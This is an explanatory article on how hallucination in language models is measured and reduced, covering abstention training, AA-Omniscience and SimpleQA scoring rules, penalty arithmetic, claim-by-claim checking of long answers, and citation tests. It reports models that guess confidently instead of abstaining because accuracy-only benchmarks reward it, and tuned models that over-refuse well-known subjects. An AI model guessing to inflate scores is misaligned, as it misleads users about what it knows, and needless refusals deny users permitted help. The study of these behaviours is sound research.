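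The training did not add knowledge. When the researchers required an answer to every question in PopQA, a set of factual questions, the original model got 20.2% right and the fourth model 20.6%. When they allowed the models to abstain, the fourth model declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted was 40%, compared with 22% for the original. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to 14, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had learned to leave out much of what it would have got wrong, but more than a third of the claims in its long answers were still false.

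### Learning when to abstain

Models can also learn to abstain without reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones fell from 43% to about 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

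Becker and colleagues applied a similar idea to longer answers. They split each training answer into claims, questioned the base model about each one, and removed those it couldn't consistently recall. If too little remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. Tuning on the edited answers instead of the originals raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. But it also raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252 out of 500 requested biographies, and halved the total number of supported claims. Most of the refusals were for people the model tuned on the original answers had made things up about. On a broader set of subjects, the model tuned on the edited answers also refused to describe some well-known ones.

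Another option is to leave the assistant unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and compared the trained selector with a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter.

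The selector worked much less well on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. It answered only 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were marked wrong. Terven and colleagues rewarded each system for right answers and penalized it for wrong ones, and the selector scored slightly worse than a system that always abstains. Some answers marked wrong were correct but missing from the answer key, though correcting the ones found in a partial check did not change that result. The selector had been trained and adjusted on TriviaQA, so what it learned about when to abstain did not carry over reliably to other questions.

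### One base model at three stages

The Allen Institute for AI released the 7-billion-parameter version of its assistant OLMo 3 after each of the later stages of training, so the effects of those stages can be compared directly. Becker and colleagues asked every version for the same 500 biographies. After instruction tuning, 30.7% of the model's claims were supported. The figure rose to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Over the same three stages, refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229.

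All three versions come from one base model. The gain after reinforcement learning also shows that such training doesn't always make a model guess more, although it did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. On a second test, which covered a wider range of subjects, the three versions scored 77.9%, 76.6% and 78.5%. That test alone would suggest that the later training made almost no difference to factual accuracy.

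Nearly all the models in these experiments have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in a leading assistant. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, which suggests that developers' full training methods do more good than the worst of these results imply. But better pretraining could also explain the fall, and separating its effect from that of tuning would require testing a leading model on the same questions before and after tuning.

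## How hallucination rates are computed for short answers

Testing a model on short factual questions produces three main counts: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers compute at least five rates from these counts. Two of them are called "hallucination rate", and one can be 20 times the other for the same model on the same test.

### Five rates from three counts

Suppose a test has N questions, and a model gets *c* of them right, gets *i* wrong and abstains on the rest. Then

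- accuracy = c / N
- overall error rate = i / N
- error rate when answering = i / (c + i)
- hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) = i / (N − c)
- net score = (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate in this list is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) defined it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the results. The table gives every rate for three made-up models, each tested on 1,000 questions.

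| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 500 | 950 |
| Wrong | 224 | 20 | 45 |
| Abstained | 96 | 480 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 50% | 95% |
| Overall error rate | 22.4% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Error rate when answering | 24.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 70% | 4% | 90% |
| Net score | 45.6% | 48% | 90.5% |

C has the highest accuracy and also the highest hallucination rate. There were only 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 45 of them, or 90%. Someone who asks C a question from this test has only a 4.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. OpenAI uses this overall error rate as its hallucination rate, so it would report 4.5% for C.

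The Artificial Analysis rate is useful because it measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The overall error rate can't isolate that, because it also falls whenever a model learns more facts. C makes few errors because it knows a lot, but it guesses at nearly everything it doesn't know, which is a concern for anyone planning to use it on harder questions.

When accuracy is high, though, the rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If C had correctly answered one of the five questions it declined, its 45 errors would have been divided by 49 instead of 50, and its hallucination rate would have risen from 90% to 92%.

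The error rate when answering is the most useful figure for someone who already has an answer. About one in four of A's answers is wrong, compared with one in 26 of B's. But this rate ignores abstentions, so a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would have an error rate of 0%.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

A gets more questions right than B but also gets many more wrong, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, measured in right answers. The score is then

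(c − L × i) / N

With L = 0 this is accuracy, and with L = 1 it is the net score.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 49% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 45.6% | 48% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 44% | 81.5% |
| 9 | −133.6% | 32% | 54.5% |

A has 180 more right answers than B and 204 more wrong ones, so the two tie when the penalty L for each wrong answer is about 0.88 (204 × L = 180). A pub quiz team that loses nothing for a wrong guess would do better with A. For someone checking drug doses, a penalty of 3 is probably too low, and even at that penalty, A's errors cancel almost all of its right answers.

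C's Artificial Analysis hallucination rate is more than 20 times B's, yet C scores higher than B until the penalty exceeds 18. The rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models that differ a lot in knowledge.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that reports these rates is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. The agent reworded or dropped any that were ambiguous or relied too much on one document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about when the Python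 3.13 documentation was last modified.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested each one on models from many leading developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Error rates on this set are therefore much higher than they would be on everyday questions.

The models answer from memory, without web search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is marked partially correct, "28.0" is marked incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain of the value is marked not attempted. Partially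 correct answers count towards N, but the formulas treat them as neither right nor wrong.

The first grader was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models the researchers tried. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini grader with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the launch results, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

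Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 26%, but this figure is easy to misunderstand. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, which is about 22% of all the questions. About 58% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 56%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but the two models' answers were about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

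Declining to answer can be easier for a model with less knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Version 1.1 and the latest scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

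Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leaders before the new models of November. Different models led on each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong, so it closely resembles the made-up model A. The only values that fit both Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate are an accuracy of about 59% and an overall error rate of about 5%. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank above Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Argon's rate of 4% is the lowest, but its accuracy must have been below 50%, or its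 net score would have put it in the top three.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best models have clearly learned a great deal since the launch, but newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives overall error rates of 22.0% for Fable 5 and 23.8% for Fable 5.1. Subtracting these from accuracy gives both models a net score of 43.4. If wrong answers are given more weight than right ones, the newer model was slightly worse.

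### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose three marks many later tests copied, covers general subjects. People wrote the questions, and a second person answered each one independently to confirm the reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues suggested two ways to combine accuracy and errors in one number. One is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer, an idea that Jackson and colleagues adopted for their net score. The other is the F-score, an average of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It uses the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low, and simplifies to

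F = 2c / (N + c + i)

Model A has an F-score of 71% and B has 66%, so the F-score ranks A first while the net score ranks B first. The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. One more answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so answering raises a model's F-score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score. Guessing therefore helps weaker models more, since this threshold is about 36% for A but 10% for a model with an F-score of 20%.

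Google researchers published *SimpleQA Verified* in 2025 because the original SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and too many questions on a few subjects. They cut it to 1,000 questions and gave a range of acceptable values for many of the numerical answers. They kept the original three marks and F-score.

SimpleQA scores also depend on which tools a model is allowed to use. OpenAI said in 2025 that some models scored nearly 100%, presumably with web search, since GPT-5 answers only about half of the questions correctly from memory.

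### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

On SimpleQA, two small OpenAI models had almost the same accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that listed only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most leaderboards reward guessing over abstaining, and that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist. If a right answer earns 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, then a guess with any chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than an abstention. For the same reason, a student should answer every question on an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. Developers use test scores to choose between training methods and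 versions of a model, so over time they will tend to choose the ones that guess.

Better pretraining or web search can fill some of the gaps in a model's knowledge, but some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. On those questions, guessing always gives a model a higher expected accuracy score than admitting it doesn't know.

### When an answer is worth the risk

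Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. That means q(1 + L) > L, or

q > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0%, so the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

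The rule also explains the tie between models A and B. A gave 384 more answers than B, with 180 more right and 204 more wrong. If the models differed only in those extra answers, each had a 46.9% chance of being right. That matches the rule's threshold at a penalty of 0.88, where A and B tie. At higher penalties, the extra answers lower A's score.

A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when q > t. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts the scores back to 1, 0 and −L, where L = t / (1 − t). Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it needs no calculation. If an abstention earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

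Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Students know whether an exam has negative marking and guess accordingly, but an ordinary test doesn't give a model this information. If the prompt states the penalty, the model can guess freely when wrong answers lose no points and abstain more when they lose many.

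When the researchers ran the two small OpenAI models themselves, o4-mini again had the higher plain accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%. They then told both models that there was no penalty for wrong answers and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could apparently answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, and had scored lower in the first run because it abstained on 63% of the questions.

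### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring could discourage developers from using a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

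In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
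| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the overall error rate. The check cut it from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also discarded some correct answers, so accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points across the four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

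When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. The researchers emphasise this result, but they used a different procedure in the no-penalty condition. The original check works by having the model abstain, which is useless when the prompt forbids abstaining, so they had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points in that condition therefore don't show that the original check improves accuracy.

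Second, the check also raised all four scores when there was a penalty that the prompt didn't mention. A test only has to penalise errors for a method like this to improve scores. Stating the penalty also leads the models to adjust their own behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models didn't adjust enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were badly overconfident even when told the rule. The experiment would be worth repeating on the several newer generations of models released since.

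### How common tests treat abstentions

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Most of the ten came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The ten included the science questions of GPQA, the programming tasks of SWE-bench and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests out of ten, but even WildBench gives little credit for abstaining. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest abstention could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

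This survey supports the argument, though less strongly than the figure of nine out of ten suggests. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions, where a failed attempt often does little harm. For example, a programmer can run code and see that it doesn't work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) likewise says that attempts that might fail are useful when writing software, but that a model should never make up a fact.

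Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and reports a calibration error, which is low when stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is no substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still mislead any user who ignored its stated confidence.

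Since the survey, Artificial Analysis has given AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of nine tests. Accuracy accounts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate for 5%. This is some progress because it rewards abstaining, but the combination is strange. Of the 15 available points, model A would earn 8.3, B would earn 9.8 and C would earn 10.0. C has nearly twice as many right answers as B and only 25 more wrong ones, so most users would see a much bigger difference between them than these totals show. If C correctly answered one more of the questions it had declined, its total would fall slightly, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Using the net score instead would avoid this problem.

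### Would stated penalties work?

People rarely tell an assistant how serious a wrong answer would be, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty of 3 and still guess whenever a user just asks a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, and that such tests could measure whether a model can infer how serious an error would be without being told. A good score with stated penalties shows that a model can control its guessing, which is necessary for reliability but not enough.

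Someone also has to choose a default penalty for wrong answers when a question doesn't state one. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they attach no numbers. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, and whether A or B scores higher depends on which penalty is chosen.

The AA-Omniscience prompt includes a warning that a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, but Jackson and colleagues describe the instruction only as answering when "confident". The net score rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would abstain on many questions it would probably have got right, so following the instruction carefully would lower its score. Stating the penalty in the prompt would be an easy fix.

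It is harder to establish that scoring is a main cause of hallucinations. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a different method, but not that developers would change their training in response. The TruthRL experiment, which changed only the reward for abstaining, is better evidence that incentives matter during training. Neither experiment tested whether leaderboards lead developers to choose the wrong rewards, though this seems likely given how prominently developers advertise their accuracy scores.

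A model that always abstains scores zero at every penalty. That score would have placed it fourth out of 36 on AA-Omniscience at launch, and its Artificial Analysis hallucination rate would have been 0%. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the net score but think it matters little in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a right one helps, it makes sense to rank a model that always abstains above one with a negative net score, because the second model does more harm than good on those questions. But a single penalty can't distinguish a model that always abstains from one whose right and wrong answers cancel out, since both score zero. Testing at several penalties can, because the model that always abstains ranks last when the penalty is zero.

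## How long answers and citations are checked

A short answer can get a single mark, but a long one may make dozens of claims, some true and some false. A single mark would treat a biography with one wrong date the same as one that was entirely invented. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by ChatGPT into individual facts and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, their source supported some of the facts but not others.

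Researchers therefore usually check long answers one claim at a time, as Arena does for its factuality leaderboard. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact.
2. Discard whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and fiction.
3. Look for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Mark each claim as supported or unsupported.
5. Combine the marks into a score.

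### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into claims, starting from a draft split by InstructGPT, and other freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

supported claims / all claims

and a system's FActScore is its average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out abstentions. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet the first and third conditions, which is why the researchers chose them.

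InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography, which a test with short answers would not show. This may be because the basic facts come first and early mistakes lead to later ones.

PerplexityAI scored lower than one might expect from a system that could have copied Wikipedia. This is partly because irrelevant claims counted as failures, and PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Wikipedia supported about 85% of PerplexityAI's relevant claims, 65% of ChatGPT's and 49% of InstructGPT's.

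Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check each claim against them. Its scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. They ran it on 6,500 biographies written by 13 other models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks claims against Google Search. SAFE extracts claims using FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague ones so they make sense on their own, and drops those it judges not worth checking. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model then writes a search query for each claim, reads the short extracts Google returns, and uses them to write a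 better query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

### What counts as one claim

An answer's factuality score can depend on how the checker splits it into claims. Suppose an assistant writes that Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1995. The correct year is 1993. If the checker splits the sentence into three claims (he founded it, in California, in 1995), two are correct and the sentence scores 67%. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps an event and its details together as one claim and requires evidence for every part, so the same sentence scores 0%.

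*DecMetrics* (2025) notes that a text's score depends on how many claims the checker finds in it. Overlapping claims make this worse. From one passage about Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If all four passed, an answer containing that passage and one false claim would score 80%, but it would score 50% if the passage counted as one claim. SAFE also extracted the trivially true claim "3.2 is a number".

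Claims can also lose their context. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and nobody can check that claim without knowing who "his" refers to. VeriScore addresses this by showing the extracting model the neighbouring sentences. But a method can add too much context, and one of the extraction methods examined in *TriQua* (2026) sometimes added information that the original text didn't contain. Other claims lose their meaning when they are split. If an answer states that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, checking the pieces separately would miss the claimed connection between them.

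Current models seem to be good at splitting simple text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own. However, claims that accurately reflect an answer can still be repetitive or trivial.

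Discarding uncheckable material matters more for some kinds of writing than others. Song and colleagues found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories. SAFE's extraction step kept uncheckable items such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". When three people compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The setup favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the least uncheckable material and the researchers had skipped SAFE's last filtering step to save money. They had also found that this step sometimes removed checkable claims.

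### Unsupported claims and false ones

An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because the results left part of the claim unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% does not mean that 45% of the claims are false.

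FActScore has the same problem on a smaller scale. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 43% of cases, a Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the main evidence against the claim was that Wikipedia didn't mention it. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which could easily be true. In 10%, the human checkers had made a mistake, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself.

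Searching the whole web helps with gaps in Wikipedia, but SAFE uses only the extracts shown in search results. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. The risk is greatest for specialised subjects, where the details are often deep inside a paper.

### Why precision rewards saying little

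An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Precision is easy to raise by saying less, which Min and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation of FActScore. A biography that gives only a person's name and profession may score 100%, higher than a thorough one with a few mistakes.

A second measure, recall, is meant to correct this by rewarding completeness. True recall would be the share of all the relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer about the French Revolution. SAFE's designers got around this by choosing a number K of supported claims that counts as complete. If an answer has S supported claims and U unsupported ones, then

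- precision P = S / (S + U)
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table compares a cautious answer with a fuller one.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Long answer | 34 | 6 | 85% | 92% | 92% |

The short answer scores higher when K is 11 or less, and the long one does when K is 12 or more, so choosing K means judging how much detail users want. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of task to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. This is practical, but adding wordier models to the comparison can lower a terse model's score even if its answers stay the same. The choice is easier when the user has supplied the facts to include, and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form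 Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of those facts.

F1@K also encourages guessing. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + U + K)

This is the F-score used for SimpleQA with K in place of the number of questions, so it rewards guesses in the same way. An answer that scores 60% would gain, on average, from adding claims that are only 31% likely to be right. But once the answer has K supported claims, a new claim raises the score only if it is more likely to be supported than the existing ones are on average.

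Recall of this kind also doesn't show whether the answer includes the facts that matter. An answer with thirty true statements about a drug's history would get a perfect recall score at K = 30, even if the user had asked about the dose and the answer omitted it.

### A low error rate over many claims

A small share of wrong claims can still affect a large share of answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one error is

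1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

For an answer with 30 claims to have only a 5% chance of containing an error, the error rate would have to be about 0.17% per claim. Fan and colleagues report that the hallucination rate on LongFact can be as low as about 1% for models in the GPT-5 family, even without web search. At that rate, the chance of an error in a 30-claim answer would be 26%.

One mistake often leads to others, so errors are not independent. A biography that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong. If 2% of claims are wrong, an answer with 30 claims has 0.6 errors on average, but if errors always came in threes, only 20% of answers would contain any. Evaluators therefore have to count the answers with at least one error directly. The share of such answers is more useful than the error rate per claim to someone who will act on the whole answer.

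### Tests with a supplied document

Checking is simpler when the assistant must work from a document the grader can also see. Google's FACTS Grounding tests assistants this way, as does the hallucination leaderboard of the AI company Vectara, which has models summarise documents and measures how often they add something the document doesn't support. Many companies also have assistants work from documents, using software that first retrieves relevant passages from their files.

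Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara has tracked these rates since 2023 with a language model trained to detect unsupported content. Because such detectors have limits, they developed FaithJudge, which uses a large language model as the grader. Vectara also replaced its original documents with a harder set because so many models scored near the top that the leaderboard no longer separated them well.

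FACTS Grounding is part of a wider suite of factual tests from Google. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that one of Google's own models led the suite's rankings. Google documents its methods in detail and keeps some test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Even so, Hacks/Hackers reasonably wanted researchers with no ties to an AI company to repeat the tests.

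Passing such a test shows that an answer agrees with the document, but the document may be wrong, as in the earlier example of the Olympics on Mars. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore labels every claim twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether the retrieved text supports it. Fan and colleagues add that a document test partly measures how well a model follows instructions, since a model can fail just by using its own knowledge when told not to.

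### HalluHard and the two ways a citation can fail

When an assistant chooses its own sources, the grader must check whether each one exists and whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test both. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The legal questions include bar exam problems, such as whether a witness may testify about what a defendant told him.

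After the assistant answers, a second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To save money, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three non-programming fields and checked up to five randomly chosen claims from each reply.

For each claim, the grading system searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it then opens the most promising pages and PDFs and extracts the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It judges the reference and the content separately, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either fails. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the model cited it correctly, but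 SimpleQA allows only questions whose answers don't change.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks for invented packages, functions and installation commands. It counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds even one. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested for their February 2026 paper.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
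|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

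Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate, at about 30%. Without search, its rate was 60%, higher than GPT-5.2-thinking's. Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or to Opus on programming, where the small increases in their rates could be due to chance.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, so these rates don't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote from memory was false. Citing detailed sources from memory is also very hard. The averages combine a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole replies in the fourth.

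Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. The last column of the next table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of claims with a correct reference that had unsupported content.

| Model | Reference failed | Content unsupported | Content unsupported, reference correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
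| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that don't exist or getting the details of real ones wrong. But about a quarter of Opus's claims with a correct reference, and about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's, still included content the grader couldn't find support for. Checking only that each cited paper exists would have caught few of these errors.

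The difference between the two models may be due more to which sources they chose than to how carefully they read them. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often found research papers. Many of the papers were PDFs, which the models could not open from the search links. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite the paper correctly but still has to guess what the results section contains.

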